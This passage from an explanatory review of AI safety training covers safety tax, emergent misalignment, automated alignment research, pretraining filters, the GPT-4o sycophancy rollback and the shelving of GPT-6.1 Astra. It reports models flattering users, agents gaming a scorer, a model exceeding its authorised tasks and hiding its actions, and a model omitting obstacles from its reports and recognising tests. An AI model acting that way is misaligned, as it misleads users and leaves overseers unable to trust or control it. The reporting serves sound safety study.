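| Base model, before reasoning training | 40.4%, 16.7% | 40.4%, 16.7% | 40.4%, 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 58.6%, 60.4% | 55.6%, 50.7% | 49.5%, 29.5% |
| After DirectRefusal | 35.4%, 0.8% | 40.4%, 6.3% | 34.9%, 1.2% |
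| After SafeChain | 51.5%, 30.8% | 54.6%, 42.1% | 41.4%, 30.5% |

DirectRefusal made all three models much safer but removed the whole benefit of reasoning training. The average accuracy of s1.1-32B across two mathematics tests and GPQA fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the base model's 40.8%. SafeChain reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less. LIMO32B lost eight points of accuracy after SafeChain and gave slightly more harmful answers than before, although Huang and colleagues state that either dataset significantly improves safety.

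They conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" in this way of building a model, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The science and mathematics test questions aren't harmful, so a policy could refuse the harmful prompts and still answer the test questions exactly as before. On these tests, the constraint itself therefore requires almost no loss, and nearly all of the measured loss is excess loss. It probably came from the training data, which contained refusals but no ordinary reasoning problems. Guan and Li's reinforcement-learning baseline had a similar flaw, since it was trained only on failed scenarios.

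The constraint can make a model less useful on borderline prompts. Huang and colleagues give the example of a harmful question that asks for "the f word" in Spanish, but a language student might have a good reason to ask it. No training method can avoid this loss of usefulness if the safety rule treats the question as harmful.

Work in 2026 has mostly tried to reduce the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the total drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, without separating the loss that safety requires from any excess. Its method teaches a model to reason about safety, selects training prompts of moderate difficulty, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax* describes a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.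 This limits how much the weights change, but does not necessarily limit how much the answers change.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, presents the strongest challenge to the idea of a general conflict between safety and reasoning. The three safest models were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. So a model can reason well and still be comparatively safe. But these models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much safety training reduced any one model's reasoning ability. The paper also finds that later post-training can weaken safety, as reasoning training did in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

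### Undoing a fault with 140 examples

Some faults are easy to repair. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced this effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained the model further on good examples and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to 44 test prompts.

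After 35 steps of training on secure code, the misalignment score was 0.1%, which the paper attributes to one ambiguous answer. At four examples per step, 35 steps would use 140 examples, but the paper gives 120. Training instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

The repaired model that trained on health advice had lost most of the malicious behaviour that spread from the original fault of writing insecure code, but it was still more likely to write such code than the other repaired model. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misaligned behaviour became less common, but some had not returned to normal levels after 180 steps.

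Wang and colleagues caution that their result covers only this type of misalignment. The misalignment also came from a short round of fine-tuning, and misalignment that developed over months of post-training may be much harder to remove.

They also found a way to correct the model while it runs, without changing its weights. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and one of these, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Subtracting this feature from the network's activity suppressed the misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this kind of steering in four open-weight models and brought misaligned models back almost to normal.

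Using the same idea during training can increase misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment in which steering a model away from such a feature while it trained on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. The experiment used one small model and one training run per condition. In other tests, removing the feature throughout training reduced misalignment, in one case from 21.4% to 9.8%.

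The features may also help with testing. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became more active at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. A developer who relied on the score alone would have missed the change. The feature can't replace a verifier, since it may not respond to other kinds of faults, but it gives the developer a second source of evidence.

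### Automating the search for a repair

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested small repairs for ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and power seeking. AI agents did the research. For each fault, five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

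1. An agent reads earlier results and proposes a training method.
2. A monitor checks its code, and rejects any method that uses test data or copies a stronger model.
3. The method trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety tests and three tests of general ability.
5. The agents share the result and try again.

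A repair's score on each safety test is the share of the gap it closes between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which makes it hard to succeed by improving on only one test. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its arithmetic mean is 60%, but its geometric mean is zero.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the result on a safety test that the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In conversations with Petri, an automated auditor, the repaired models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

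The repairs reduced the faults but did not remove them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The limit on side effects is also fairly loose. Chen and colleagues reject a method if its 95% confidence interval on any ability test lies entirely below the original model's interval. On a 500-question test, a method could lower accuracy from 60% to 52% and still pass, because the two intervals, roughly 56–64% and 48–56%, overlap slightly. The ability tests cover only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the repairs may have harmed other abilities. They also didn't test whether a repair survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

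They compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method did better on all seven faults that the researchers worked on. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

A second experiment is closer to a real developer's choice. Chen and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some safety-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent could choose only the training data. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 datasets. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after full training. Published post-training procedures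 for other models have used 300,000 to 1.4 million comparisons.

This suggests that a small fine-tune can achieve much of the improvement that full post-training does on known faults. But the agent used the same audit to select its data that Chen and colleagues used to judge the result, so the 65% is probably too high.

A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more serious danger. Automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer could then be wrongly confident that a model is safe. The risk is greatest for work that is hard to check, whereas Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults with established tests.

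### Building safety into the pretraining data

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns its misaligned personas during pretraining and that later fine-tuning only strengthens them. If so, changing the pretraining data might prevent these personas from forming, whereas post-training only suppresses them.

Some experiments support this. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But a filtered model could still use such information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering is also better suited to keeping knowledge out of a model than to preventing bad conduct, since no particular set of documents teaches a model to flatter people.

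In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues pretrained models of the same size with extra synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, which reduced a measure of misalignment from 45% to 9%. The effect shrank after post-training but didn't disappear.

It is less clear which existing documents a developer should remove. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of the features that control emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. A filter that removed every story about a villain might therefore discard a lot of harmless text. The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because Vetter and colleagues added the documents after pretraining and didn't test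 leaving them out from the start.

Developers can make changes at more than one stage of training. OpenAI attributes the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Such broad changes are practical for a new model, but repeating pretraining for a model already in use is worth the cost only if cheaper corrections have failed or the fault is very serious.

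### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished the release on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

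OpenAI started with a quick run-time correction and then rolled back the whole update. It had an earlier version that millions of people had already used, so it didn't need to find the exact cause first. The update also included changes meant to improve memory and use fresher data, and a full rollback would have removed those too.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

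The formula for the best policy shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a candid answer and a flattering one, the old reward favours the candid answer by 1 point, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training on the old reward reduces the probability of flattery to 12%. If a new signal favours the flattering answer by 1.5 points, flattery leads by half a point overall and its probability rises to 73%, so a small change in the total reward reverses the model's usual behaviour.

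A separate constraint on sycophancy, as in Safe RLHF, could have prevented this, because the multiplier would have risen as flattery became more common. But that requires a way to measure sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The results of its automated evaluations and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

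After the rollback, OpenAI planned to revise its training methods and system prompts and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. According to experts cited by Fortune (2025), targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but solving the problem would require larger changes to training. Chen and colleagues' repairs for sycophancy partly succeeded, which is consistent with this view.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

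On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user and did not always disclose what it had done. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. This time the company found the fault before release, so it did not have to roll back the model, and users could keep the older one.

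Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a difficult task, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

Some of this trade-off may be unavoidable. Suppose that 10 tasks in 100 can be finished only by using an account that the user hasn't authorised. The constraint requires the model to leave those 10 unfinished or ask for permission. If the model also gives up on 20 tasks that it could have finished with the access it had, those 20 failures are unnecessary, and better training could prevent them.

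Tests of the older model show how hard this kind of fault is to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Mint reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was safer.

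OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Seven weeks is a short time to pretrain a frontier model and prepare it for release, so the company probably did further post-training on an existing base model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. That restriction works like a crude safety filter because it blocks a whole class of actions regardless of what the model outputs.

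The new model did not fully solve the reporting problem. According to the summary in OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A statistical bound from clean test runs applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both, and a model that can tell them apart may not.
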